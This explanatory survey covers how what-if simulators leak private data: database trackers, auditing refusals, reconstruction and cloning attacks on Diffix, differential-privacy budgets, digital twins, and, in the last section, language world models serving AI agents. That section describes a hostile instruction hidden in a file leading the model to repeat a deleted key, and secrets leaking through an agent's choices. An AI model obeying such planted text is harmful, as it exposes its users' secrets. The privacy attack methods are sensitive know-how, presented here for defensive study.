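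In the first version, builders had to trust Flashbots to run the firewall and the delay. Flashbots' *Bob V2 Image Guide* describes a version that moves both inside the virtual machine and denies the trader administrator rights. Builders can then use attestation to check that the expected software is running on genuine hardware, though this does not rule out side channels.

Flashbots' *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* (2025) extended the idea to individual transactions, starting with four traders. Their programs receive each transaction without its signature, and the traders themselves can see the same data after five minutes. This includes failed transactions, whose full details Flashbots had previously promised never to reveal. The delay does not protect a user who still intends to make the trade shown in their failed transaction.

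Restricting the exit is also not enough if the program's permitted output can do harm. Flashbots' *Extending Sandboxes to New MEV Types* describes how a program that sees several transactions could combine them to exploit someone's purchase. After finding a suitable purchase, the program waits for an unrelated transaction likely to run earlier in the same block. It then submits a buy order to follow that transaction and a sell order to follow the purchase. The trader profits by buying before the price rises and selling afterwards, and the victim pays more, even though no secret leaves the sandbox except through the permitted trades.

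Flashbots proposes resetting the sandbox after every transaction so that the program cannot remember earlier ones. Standard tools take about half a second to start a new sandbox, but Flashbots wants it to take about 10 milliseconds. Keeping spare sandboxes ready would help but uses more memory and processing power. The programs also need live prices from the internet. A separate program would have to collect these, and it must not be able to detect when the sandbox reads them.

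An older Flashbots system gives traders only hints about a transaction, such as which two tokens it will exchange and where, but not the amount. Traders therefore submit large batches of trades to cover the possible amounts and directions. Withholding the amount limits leakage, but it makes each trade less precise and gives the system many more trades to process.

### Useful answers that the rule forbids

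Strict noninterference rules out many of the questions people most want to ask. If a customer cannot tell whether 649 or 650 units are in stock, the permission rule requires the simulator to respond the same way to an order of 650 in both cases, even though the order would ship in only one. The simulator must therefore either refuse to answer in both cases or give a wrong answer in one. Better software cannot avoid this, because the correct answer is a fact the customer is not allowed to know. Under the same rule, a trader's program on Flashbots would have to propose the same trade whatever the private transactions were, which would defeat its purpose.

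Owners therefore make exceptions. In an example from PostgreSQL's manual, someone has a list of phone numbers, some of them private, and creates a view that shows an office assistant only the non-private ones. The view reads the list with the owner's broad permission, as the confused deputy did, but the owner has chosen what it may reveal.

Even a narrow exception, such as a view that filters out private rows, can leak data. A user can add a condition that prints every row it examines and declare that it takes almost no compute to run. PostgreSQL's planner may then run that condition before the filter, which prints the hidden rows. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL apply the filter first, but it is off by default because it can slow queries considerably.

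The warehouse owner could make a similar exception by answering only questions about orders of up to 20 items. With 677 in stock, a customer could ask all 20 questions and learn only that the stock is at least 20, which leaves 1,004 of the 1,024 stock levels possible. But a customer who needs 550 items would get no answer, and once the stock fell below 20, anyone could find the exact number.

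## How far do thresholds, noise and query budgets limit the leak?

An owner who makes exceptions often lets outsiders see totals but keeps the records behind them private. Permission checks cannot protect those records from someone who combines several permitted answers. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which regulate what each user may read, from inference controls, which prevent people from deducing confidential facts through a planned series of statistical questions. *Secure Databases* (1979) notes that access controls do not track what a system has already disclosed.

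Most of the evidence on inference controls comes from databases that return counts and totals. These databases are simpler than what-if simulators, but the evidence also applies to any scenario whose result is a sum over records. For example, if a payroll simulator reports what a department's total pay would be after a 10% raise, dividing that figure by 1.1 gives the current total.

### Subtracting one total from another

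A common control is a minimum group size, like Facebook's limit on small audiences. The system also has to refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone. Otherwise an asker could find one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for the whole database.

In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around both limits. Their example is an imaginary college with 12 employees, whose database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The asker wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor:

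| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15,000 |

Both questions are within the limits, but subtracting one answer from the other gives Dodd's exact salary. The condition that defines the smaller group is called a tracker. If either group were too small, the asker could pad both with the same unrelated people, as the Facebook researchers did with strangers from voter records.

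This tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone the asker can describe uniquely. In a database of n people with a minimum group size of k, it can be any condition that between 2k and n − 2k people meet. At the college, "is a man" qualifies because 7 of the 12 employees are men. The asker first adds the men's total, $104,000, to the women's, which gives $194,000 for everyone. Two more questions then reveal Dodd's salary:

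1. The total for people who are men or fit Dodd's description is $119,000.
2. The total for people who are women or fit Dodd's description is $90,000.

Together these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone, $194,000, from their sum leaves Dodd's $15,000. The asker can reuse the total for everyone, so each new target takes only two more questions.

A much higher minimum group size would not stop this. In a database of 10,000 people with a minimum of 2,000, any condition that 4,000 to 6,000 people meet is a general tracker. General trackers disappear only when the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, and Denning and colleagues warn that the database may not be secure even then. They conclude that severe size limits make a database useless for statistics without protecting the records.

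The attack assumes that answers are exact and that the records stay the same between questions. If a live simulator took a new snapshot for each scenario, someone could be hired between the two questions, and the subtraction would then give the wrong figure. An asker who sent both questions within a second would rarely have that problem.

### When a refusal gives the answer

The system could instead use query auditing, which means storing its earlier answers and refusing any question that would reveal a record when combined with them. If it had already given out the women's total, it would refuse to give the total for women who are not computer science professors.

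If the auditor looks at the real data to decide whether to answer, its refusals can leak information. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with three secret numbers. The asker requests their sum and learns it is 15, then requests the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

The three numbers average 5, so the largest must be at least 5. If it were 8, the auditor could safely say so, because any of the three might be the 8 and the other two could add up to 7 in many ways. The auditor needs to refuse only if the maximum is exactly 5, because then all three numbers must be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers to the asker.

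A permitted answer can also make an earlier refusal more informative. In another example from the slides, a refusal shows that two numbers are either both near the bottom of their range or both near the top. The next answer rules out the top and also locates a third number.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses this problem with a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to answer using only the new question, the earlier questions and their answers. The asker also has this information and could predict each refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example, the auditor would consider every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. If the numbers were 5, 5 and 5, the maximum would reveal all three, so the auditor would refuse to give it whatever the real numbers were. This protects the data but also withholds a harmless answer when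 the numbers are 2, 5 and 8.

An auditor has to refuse many more questions when the data is yes/no. Suppose it refuses a question whenever some possible database would give a revealing answer. A count of how many people in a group have a disease could always reveal everyone's status, because the answer might equal the size of the group. The auditor would therefore refuse every such count.

The auditor also needs to know which values are possible. Shmatikov gives three totals involving four secrets: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. These equations have many solutions if the secrets can be any real numbers, but if each secret must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1. The last two equations show that x equals y, and x and y cannot both be 1 because the first total would then be at least 2.

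*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditing method whose refusals don't leak information and which handles a mixture of sums, maximums and minimums. A full simulator would be harder to audit, because its answer might come from thousands of steps that no short list of equations can describe.

Auditing also depends on whether accounts share a query history. If each account has its own, two people can each ask for one of the totals in the table above and privately subtract one from the other. If all accounts share one history, the first person to ask for the women's total prevents everyone else from getting the other total.

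### How much error prevents reconstruction?

Another approach is to answer every question but add a little noise to the answers. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too little noise fails to protect the data. As *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the result, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of a database of n people if the noise grows more slowly than √n. The number of questions needed grows only as a fixed power of n.

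To see where the square root comes from, suppose a database holds one secret yes or no for each of 10,000 people. The asker chooses random groups, each with about half the people, and asks how many in each group are a yes. Every answer is within 5 of the true count. The asker then considers every possible database and discards any that would give a count more than 5 away from any reported answer.

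If a candidate database is wrong about 1,000 people, a random group contains about 500 of them. Some of these errors raise the candidate's count and others lower it. Even if the two kinds balance overall, the count typically differs from the true one by about 16 (√1,000 / 2), so each question has at least an even chance of ruling the candidate out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible databases, but 10,000 questions would almost certainly eliminate every one that is wrong about 1,000 people or more, leaving only those that are right about more than 90% of people.

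No computer could check all those candidates one by one, so real attacks use linear programming. This method finds numbers that satisfy many linear constraints at once, and the attacker then rounds each number to yes or no.

The required error matters less for large systems. In a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. In a fleet of 100 machines, it is 10, or 10% of the fleet. An owner who limits the number of questions can also use smaller errors, since the attack needs many questions.

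### Diffix and its sticky noise

Diffix, the commercial query system whose progress reports leaked, was designed to allow unlimited questions with only a little noise. Aircloak, the startup that developed it, tried to prevent known attacks on systems of this kind. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes one version, explains that each condition in a question adds two kinds of noise:

- Static noise depends on the text of the condition. The same condition always gets the same noise, so asking again does not help an attacker average it out.
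- Dynamic noise also depends on exactly which people match the whole question. Two groups that differ by one person therefore get different noise, which is meant to prevent subtraction.

Each kind of noise that Diffix adds has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the error) of 1 person. A question with three conditions gets six pieces of noise, with a combined standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 people. Diffix also withholds counts for very small groups. The threshold varies with the group and averages four people.

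The dynamic noise depends on the data, and Gadotti and colleagues used it to extract secrets. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in his ZIP code and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks for two counts:

1. People in Bob's ZIP code who do not have HIV.
2. People in Bob's ZIP code who do not have HIV and are not 37.

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so both groups contain the same people. The noise for the conditions they share is then identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one count from the other. If Bob does not have HIV, he is only in the first group, so the groups differ and their dynamic noise does too.

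To tell these cases apart, the attacker adds a dummy condition to both questions, such as "is at least 15" when everyone in the database is an adult. The condition adds noise without changing who matches. The attacker repeats the pair with different dummy conditions and compares the two counts each time, without needing the true count. The difference between them stays the same, apart from rounding, if Bob has HIV and keeps changing if he does not.

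The researchers called this the cloning attack and tested it on three real datasets and a set of synthetic phone records. For each, they chose 1,000 people at random and tried to infer one secret fact about each person, such as whether a salary was high:

| Dataset | Records | Facts known about each target | Correct when the attack made a guess | Correct among all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, salaries | 30,162 | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
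| Credit card applications | 690 | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| US census, total income | 199,523 | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Phone locations | 2,000,000 | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The accuracy range in the paper's abstract, 93.3% to 97.1%, excludes the phone records. The attack took a median of 304 questions per person. A version that used at most 32 questions was right 91.7% of the time but could target only 55.4% of people. Limiting each account to a few hundred questions would therefore not have protected everyone.

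These results assume that the attacker knows a lot. In the salary and credit datasets, it knew every fact except the secret one, although six facts were enough to infer the secret correctly for 93% of the credit applicants. The researchers tested their own implementation of Diffix's published method, not the commercial product. The attack worked equally well after they replaced the salaries with random values, so its success was not just a matter of guessing the secret from related facts.

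The researchers released an early version of the paper in April 2018, and Aircloak replied a week later. It accepted that the attack was possible but called it impractical because the necessary conditions were rare in the datasets it had examined. The attack in that version needed outside confirmation that the target was unique in the database, and it was right only 64% to 69% of the time on the same four datasets. The later cloning attack tests for suitable targets by itself, so Aircloak's objection is much weaker against it.

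Aircloak then proposed removing conditions that have little effect on who matches, and expected to release the fix at the end of 2019. In their conference slides for *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti and Rocher object that this would leave the underlying weakness in place and might create a new one. For example, if Diffix always removed the condition "is not 15", someone who could detect the removal would learn that the database contains no 15-year-olds.

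### Reconstruction in practice

The Dinur–Nissim attack also worked on Diffix, but the attacker had to choose random groups without listing their members by number. Diffix would add noise for each number listed, so a list of 500 people would get noise with a combined standard deviation of at least √500, or about 22, which is enough to prevent an efficient reconstruction.

*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim avoided the extra noise during a bounty program in which Aircloak paid for successful attacks. They selected the group with one calculation, which multiplies each client's number by a constant, raises the result to a fractional power and checks whether a certain decimal digit is below 5. This selects about half the clients in a pattern that looks random, and Diffix adds noise for only one condition. Changing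 the constants gives a new group. In a test on 455 loan records, the attack correctly determined whether each loan had a particular status.

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individual people. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban in a database of taxi rides. They used the pickup latitude, which did not count as identifying because many rides had a latitude of zero. In the other rides, the last few decimal places of the latitude were effectively random. Their attack recovered whether passengers had paid by cash or card with over 95% accuracy. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which stopped this method but not necessarily others.

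Cohen and colleagues praise Aircloak for inviting these attacks but criticize its design for preventing only the attacks its developers know about. A what-if simulator that accepts any program as a scenario would be harder to defend this way, because its owner would have to find and ban every calculation that can select a random-looking group. Gadotti and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious series of questions, suspending accounts and charging for each question. These measures make an attack slower or more expensive but do not limit how much it can reveal.

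### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits the total leakage whatever the asker does with the answers. For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The probability density of an error x is

p(x) = (1 / 2b) · e^(−|x| / b).

The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that adding or removing one record can change the true answer. A count has sensitivity 1, so b is 1/ε. Changing the count by 1 shifts the whole curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), or e^ε, the largest factor the definition allows.

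The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b. At ε = 0.1, b is 10 and the standard deviation is 14.1. An asker who gets 100 answers to the same question, each with new noise, can average them and reduce the standard deviation to 14.1 / √100 = 1.41. But the privacy losses add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10, so a budget on the total loss limits how far the asker can average away the noise that protects each answer.

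The table compares several ways to spend a budget. Its last column assumes that the attacker knows everything about the group except whether one person belongs in the count, considers yes and no equally likely, and picks whichever is closer to the noisy result:

| Answers | Total ε | Standard deviation | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 52% |
| Average of ten at ε = 0.1 | 1 | 4.47 | 55% |
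| One at ε = 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 70% |
| Average of 100 at ε = 0.1 | 10 | 1.41 | 64% |
| One at ε = 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 99.7% |

The same total ε can carry very different risks, because the sum of the privacy losses is an upper limit and averaging repeated answers is an inefficient attack. An owner who lets askers choose ε should therefore limit how much they can use on one question as well as in total.

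Haeberlen and colleagues compare a count of patients over 40 with a count of patients named John Doe who are over 40. Both queries have a sensitivity of 1, so both get the same noise, with a standard deviation of about 14. An error of that size hardly matters if thousands of patients are over 40, but it makes the John Doe count useless, since the true value can only be 0 or 1. Changing the query to return 1,000 instead of 1 if John Doe is over 40 does not help, because this raises the sensitivity to 1,000 and the standard deviation to about 14,100.

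The same conflict arises with machines. At ε = 0.1, an answer about whether one machine would fail under a heavier load can be right only about 52% of the time, and a more accurate answer would reveal more about that machine. The system can still give a useful count of how many of 5,000 machines would fail, provided each machine's result depends only on its own record.

In a full simulation, one record can affect many others. If removing one machine could change the results for 200 machines, the sensitivity would be 200 and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2,830 machines at ε = 0.1, more than half the fleet. Airavat limits sensitivity by making the asker declare a range for each record's value and moving any value outside it to the nearest limit. This works when each record contributes separately to a sum, but not when the records interact.

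### Using up everyone's answers

A privacy budget shared by all users creates another way to deny service. One user can use it up on trivial questions and leave nothing for anyone else. A limit on computing time would not prevent this, because the questions take almost no computation.

Using up the privacy budget also does longer-lasting damage than an ordinary overload. Eight busy workers become available again when an attacker stops sending slow scenarios, but a used-up privacy budget does not recover, because the system cannot take back what it has revealed. Refilling the budget every month would restore the service but weaken the privacy guarantee. With a budget of 1 a month, the total privacy loss for a fact that stays the same for five years could reach 60.

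Giving each asker a separate budget prevents one person from using up everyone else's answers, but it encourages people to work together or open several accounts. If 100 accounts each use a budget of ε = 1 to ask the same question once, the average of their answers has a standard deviation of 0.14, so rounding it gives the exact count more than 99.9% of the time.

The owner could also divide one shared budget into equal parts. This keeps the total loss within the limit even if everyone colludes, but leaves each asker with very little:

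| Arrangement for 100 accounts | Standard deviation of one asker's best single count | Can one account block the others? | Total ε if all collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared budget of 1 | 1.41, if nobody else asks first | Yes | 1 |
| A separate budget of 1 for each account | 1.41 | No | 100 |
| A budget of 1 split equally | 141 | No | 1 |

A different design avoids deducting from the privacy budget for each query. Haeberlen and colleagues note that further calculations on a differentially private answer cause no additional privacy loss if they do not use the database again. An owner could therefore publish a noisy snapshot once and let everyone run unlimited scenarios on it, although those scenarios could still exhaust computing resources.

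The snapshot would be useful only for the kinds of scenario its owner had planned for. Suppose a company publishes a noisy count of the machines at each of its 40 sites. Each machine is at only one site, so adding or removing it changes one count by 1, and the company can release all 40 counts with a total ε of 0.1. A typical error of 14 is less than 2% at a site with 800 machines, but it makes the count meaningless at a site with six. The counts also go out of date as machines move, and every new snapshot uses more of the privacy budget.

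## How exposed are digital twins of physical systems?

A digital twin often represents a single physical system, such as a drone, pump or building, so noise that hid the system's condition would make the predictions useless. Useful predictions have to be exact or lightly rounded, and a few of them can reveal the system's present state because its future depends on that state.

### How a twin keeps up with the real machine

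A model does not wear out, but the machine it represents does. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a NIST report, give the example of a metal part that develops hairline cracks its twin does not show. To stay synchronized, a twin repeats a cycle:

1. Sensors on the machine take readings and send them to the twin.
2. The twin combines the readings with its previous estimate of the machine's state and the last command.
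3. It uses the new estimate to predict what the machine will do or to choose a command.
4. Some twins then send the command back to the machine.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Digital Twins*, describe twins that run on a cloud server or a computer near the machine and connect to the machine over a private link. The twin's state is always slightly out of date. Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL-DT*, simulated a smart home whose twins lagged by 0.49 seconds on average in a normal run, and by 4.87 seconds over 100 runs with varied conditions.

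*Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) distinguishes two ways to run a twin. In replication mode, the twin records events in the real system and replays them, so it holds the system's current state. In simulation mode, it runs in isolation on settings the user supplies. Someone querying a twin can extract the current state only if the twin holds it, as it does in replication mode.

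Either mode can reveal the machine's design, because both use a model of how it behaves. Suhail and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn that behavior by repeatedly resetting and rerunning a simulation. The model itself can be valuable, and Voas and colleagues note that software companies often guard their simulation algorithms closely.

A what-if run can combine the two modes by simulating forward from a snapshot of the live state. Such a run exposes both the state and the design. A simulation that seems independent of the live system also exposes the state if someone has copied today's sensor readings into its default settings.

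### Separating the design from the state

The simplest model of a changing machine is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t).

Here x(t) is a list of numbers describing the machine at step t, u(t) is the command it receives and y(t) is what the twin reports. The table A determines how the state changes on its own, B determines the effect of a command, and C determines which parts of the state the twin reports. If a scenario starts from a snapshot x(0), the prediction for step k is

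y(k) = CAᵏx(0) + CAᵏ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + CBu(k−1).

Only the term CAᵏx(0) depends on the real state. The others depend on the design and on commands the asker chose.

In a linear system, a user can run two scenarios from the same snapshot, one with a single unit of command at the start and the other with no commands. Subtracting the second prediction from the first removes the effect of the real state and leaves CAᵏ⁻¹B, the machine's response k steps after the command. The response to any series of commands is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of this one, so the user can predict the effect of any command. An independent simulation would reveal the same response.

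The subtraction fails if the twin updates its state between the two runs, because the difference then includes whatever changed in the real machine. But to let engineers compare two plans fairly, a twin has to start both runs from the same snapshot.

The run without commands exposes the state. Its predictions are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. If the state consists of n numbers, the first n predictions contain all the information about x(0) that this run can give. Engineers call the system observable if those predictions uniquely determine x(0).

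The state of a drone flying in a straight line is two numbers, its position and speed. With steps of one second and no commands, its position increases by its speed at each step and its speed stays the same. In the notation above, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The twin outputs only position, so C is (1, 0).

Suppose the drone is 412 meters along its route and moving at 17 meters a second. The twin predicts a position of 429 meters after one second and 446 after two. The asker subtracts the first prediction from the second to get the speed, 446 − 429 = 17, then subtracts the speed from the first prediction to get the current position, 429 − 17 = 412. If the twin reported only speed, every answer would be 17 and the asker couldn't calculate the drone's position, so that system would not be observable.

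Suppose the asker repeats the attack a second later and finds the drone at 430 meters, moving at 19 meters a second. Without a command, it would have been at 429 meters, moving at 17 meters a second. The real controller must have accelerated the drone by 2 meters per second squared, so the asker has also learned a command that the twin never reported.

If a scenario sets the position to 0 but does not change the speed, the twin predicts a position of 17 meters one second later, which still reveals the real speed.

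### What rounding leaves hidden

Now suppose the twin rounds each predicted position to the nearest 10 meters. What the asker can work out depends on how far ahead the twin will predict:

| Predictions used | Rounded answers | Possible speed (m/s) | Possible current position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 seconds ahead | 430 and 450 | 10 to 30 | 395 to 425 |
| 1 and 101 seconds ahead | 430 and 2,130 | 16.9 to 17.1 | 408 to 418 |

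Rounding hides the speed poorly over long periods because a small difference in speed becomes a large difference in position. The width of the range of possible speeds is 20 meters divided by the time between the two predictions. Limiting how far ahead the twin predicts therefore protects the speed much better than rounding alone.

The position in the second row is still uncertain by about 10 meters, but more predictions can narrow it. At 17 meters a second, successive predictions end in different digits before rounding, so they fall at different distances from the points where the rounded answer changes, and enough of them would narrow the position to about one meter. If the drone moved at exactly 20 meters a second, every prediction would end in the same digit and the 10-meter range would remain.

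An asker who can add commands has a faster method, which is to find the smallest imaginary push that changes the rounded answer. Suppose a push that adds 6 meters to the one-second prediction changes the rounded answer from 430 to 440, and any smaller push leaves it at 430. The push must have raised the unrounded prediction to 435, so without the push it is 429. The Facebook researchers used the same method with threshold audiences. Repeated halving finds the smallest such push to the nearest centimeter in ten scenarios. The twin could block this by accepting only pushes that add a multiple of 10 meters, but engineers could then no longer test small adjustments.

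Rounding hides the starting state better in systems that settle down. Suppose a tank is 40 degrees warmer than its surroundings and the difference halves every hour. After ten hours the difference is about 0.04 degrees. If the twin rounds to whole degrees, every starting difference from 0 to just under 512 degrees produces the same ten-hour answer. An owner could protect the starting temperature by withholding predictions for earlier times, though operators may need those most. The owner would also have to restrict commands, because a carefully chosen amount of simulated heat could bring the final temperature close to a rounding threshold.

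Real twins are harder to attack than these examples, since many are not linear and some include random events. Suhail and colleagues describe learning a system by rerunning its simulation but do not test this method. Varlamis and colleagues do not test extraction through scenarios either. The attack on the drone's position follows from the equations rather than from an experiment, so it does not show how many scenarios an attacker would need against a working twin.

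### A drone's damage rates

*Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024) examines a related leak, in which an eavesdropper learns a drone's design from live messages. The paper models the twin of a small fixed-wing drone, based on a real design, with sensors on its wings. The twin estimates the drone's structural health from 0 to 100 and orders either sharp or gentler turns.

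The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of a system. Their basic version had about 12.6 million distinct states and took 15 hours to check. The checker found a sequence in which the drone would execute an outdated command, and the researchers corrected the design.

They also wanted to keep the twin's model of the drone secret. In their threat model, an eavesdropper on the link between drone and twin sees the drone's exact health and next action at each step. The eavesdropper already knows the current state, so the remaining secret is how much damage each action does on average.

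Noninterference would forbid this leak. For systems with random behavior, it requires that for any two runs, there is a third possible run in which an outsider sees the same things as in the first but the secrets are those of the second. Huang and colleagues consider this requirement impractical for digital twins, so they allow the messages to reveal something about the damage rates and calculate how quickly an eavesdropper's estimate of those rates improves.

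They assume that action i removes a random number of health points, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. This distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The eavesdropper estimates λᵢ by averaging the damage over the N times the drone takes that action. The estimate is correct on average, and the chance that it is wrong by d or more is at most

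λᵢ / (Nd²).

In the researchers' drone model, a sharp turn has a 5% chance of causing damage, so λ = 0.05 is a reasonable example. After 1,250 sharp turns, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is at most 10%. For 125 turns or fewer, the formula's limit on that chance is at least 100%, which is uninformative.

The result puts an upper limit on the eavesdropper's error, but an owner needs a lower limit. Huang and colleagues treat it as a guarantee about leakage, though a better method might learn the rates from fewer messages. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, partly provides the lower limit. No estimate of the damage rate λ from N sharp turns that is correct on average can have a standard deviation below √(λ/N). After 100 sharp turns that minimum is 0.022, nearly half the damage rate.

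Someone who already knew the rates for a similar drone could do better. The researchers' estimator uses no such knowledge and treats the rates for different actions as unrelated, which they admit may not be practical. They also assume each loss of health is independent of the others.

Scenario queries would make the same secret much easier to obtain. An eavesdropper has to wait for 1,250 real sharp turns, which would take about 62 of the drone's 100 health points, whereas someone who can query the twin could simulate those turns without damaging anything. If the twin reported the average expected damage, one scenario would reveal the rate.

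### Facts that the sensors missed

The data a twin receives also affects what it can leak. Varlamis and colleagues require a twin to update its state only from what its sensors report. In a simulated test, the developers also have a record of what happened, including attacks the sensors missed. They may use this record to score the twin afterwards, but the twin must not read it.

To test the rule, the researchers broke it on purpose in five simulated cases. They call the result an "oracle-leaking twin", where "oracle" means the record of true events and not a service that attackers can question. The table compares what the twins reported after their observations were lost:

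| Simulated case | Twin that followed the rule | Twin that read hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages to a traffic signal | No alerts | Detected every attack |
| Unapproved device in a public space | No alert | Reported the device |
| Attack on the controls of an industrial tank | No alerts | Detected all six attack messages |
| Break-in at a smart home | Weaker conclusions | Gave a complete account |
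| Compromised hospital monitor | No alert | Gave a confident alert |

The faulty twins looked more capable, which could make the fault hard to notice. Developers also have a reason to give a twin extra data, because the twin that followed the rule detected only 28% of attack messages on average in 100 runs of the traffic case under varied conditions.

In these tests, hidden facts leaked into the twin, not out to the person querying it. But once a twin uses a fact, its answers can reveal it. For example, if an owner connects maintenance records to a twin, its answers to what-if queries may reveal repairs that no sensor detected. The owner can check for this by changing the records, keeping the sensor readings the same, and seeing whether the answers change.

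All five cases used synthetic data, and the researchers introduced the fault themselves. The results show what the fault looks like, but not how often it occurs in working twins.

### Access to the twin

A digital twin gathers in one place the readings of scattered sensors that each reveal only a little about a machine. Voas and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the twin gets all of that data. They recommend giving staff access only to the data they need, requiring strong authentication such as hardware keys, and encrypting data in storage and in transit. They also advise a zero-trust design, in which each part of the system protects itself against all the others.

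Suhail and colleagues suggest assigning permissions by job role and keeping a permanent record of who changes the simulation settings. In *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), Zemskov, Fu and colleagues recommend isolating simulation functions from outside access and setting limits for every person or program that uses the twin.

These controls can keep strangers out, but a contractor with permission to run scenarios would pass every check and could calculate the drone's position. The owner should therefore treat permission to run scenarios from a live snapshot as permission to read the state, unless tight limits apply to the predictions and commands. A contractor who only needs to know how the drone handles could use a separate simulation with an invented starting position.

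### When scenarios delay the sensor data

Scenarios can also interfere with synchronization if they run on the computer that processes sensor readings. A few slow scenarios could then leave the twin, like the overloaded Ethereum server, working from old data. If the twin also controls the machine, it might send commands too late.

Zemskov and colleagues warn that denial-of-service attacks can disrupt both automation and simulation. In the traffic case from *SEAL-DT*, Varlamis and colleagues sent 50 forged messages in half a second through a queue with room for three. The queue dropped 47, so the twin detected only 6% of the attack, although a separate safety check kept the forged messages from changing the signal. The attack used messages rather than scenarios, but a twin too busy running scenarios to read its sensor data would miss observations in the same way.

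An owner can protect synchronization by copying each snapshot to a separate computer and running the scenarios there. Suhail and colleagues similarly propose running security exercises in a virtual machine so that the exercises do not disturb the twin's link to the real system. The separate computer needs the same access controls as the one hosting the twin, because the snapshot contains the same real state.

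## What changes when the simulator is a language model working for an AI agent?

A digital twin computes its predictions from stored numbers, while a language world model writes them as text, based on a description of the real system in its prompt. The language model never runs the program it is asked about, so it can be wrong where a copy of the machine would be right. Its predictions may also repeat anything in the description.

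The asker is now an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The agent usually has permission to read the machine it works on, so the main threat comes from outsiders. Someone who writes a web page or file that the agent reads can influence which commands it tries, and so submit scenarios through an agent that has more access than they do.

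### Predicting a command's result

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two language world models that the Qwen Team trained on more than 10 million records of agents at work in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. For a terminal, the prompt opens with instructions, the allowed commands and a description of the machine. The paper's example gives the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and current folder. The history of the session follows. If c is the opening of the prompt, o₁ to oₜ are the outputs so far and a₁ to aₜ are the commands, the model predicts the next output as

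ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ).

The last command, aₜ, is the scenario, and everything else stands in for the real state. An agent can use the model to check a command before running it:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The software around the agent sends the command and the history to the world model.
3. The world model writes the output it expects and an exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded.
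4. The agent reads the prediction, then runs the command, changes it or drops it.
5. If the agent runs the command, the real output joins the history.

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) does something similar for programs. According to *CWM* (2025), its training data included more than 120 million Python functions, with a record of how each line changed the program's variables. The model can therefore step through a program in text without a Python interpreter.

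The Qwen Team mostly used its models as practice environments for training other agents, where the machine can be imaginary and hold no secrets. Meta released CWM under a noncommercial license for research on writing code. Neither developer's main aim was to check live commands.

### Secrets that the machine has deleted

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines what could go wrong if an agent relied on these checks. The first concern is the model's context, the text it reads before each prediction. The context needs to include the full session history so that the model can keep track of the machine. Suppose the agent creates a temporary key, displays it once and deletes it. A fresh copy of the machine might no longer contain the key, but the context still does. A hostile instruction hidden in a file could then lead the model to repeat the key in a later prediction.

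An outsider does not normally see the predictions, but Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick the agent into revealing them or watch whether the agent goes on to run a command. The second method is a side channel, because a decision that depends on a secret reveals up to one bit about it to anyone who can see the command's effects.

An attacker would need at least 20 such decisions to be sure of a six-digit login code. An unreliable world model would slow the attack but not stop it. If the signal were wrong at random one time in ten, each decision would reveal about half a bit, and the attacker would need roughly twice as many. These figures come from information theory, not from an experiment. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately published no end-to-end attack, so their paper does not show that anyone can extract a secret from a working agent this way.

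A developer can instruct the model to keep a secret, but this is not an access control, because the model still reads the secret and may leak it by mistake. For search tasks, for example, the Qwen Team puts the correct answer in some training prompts along with an instruction not to leak it. Replacing a key with a placeholder before the output is added to the history is safer, and the prediction rarely depends on the key's exact characters.

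### A test with 700 scripts

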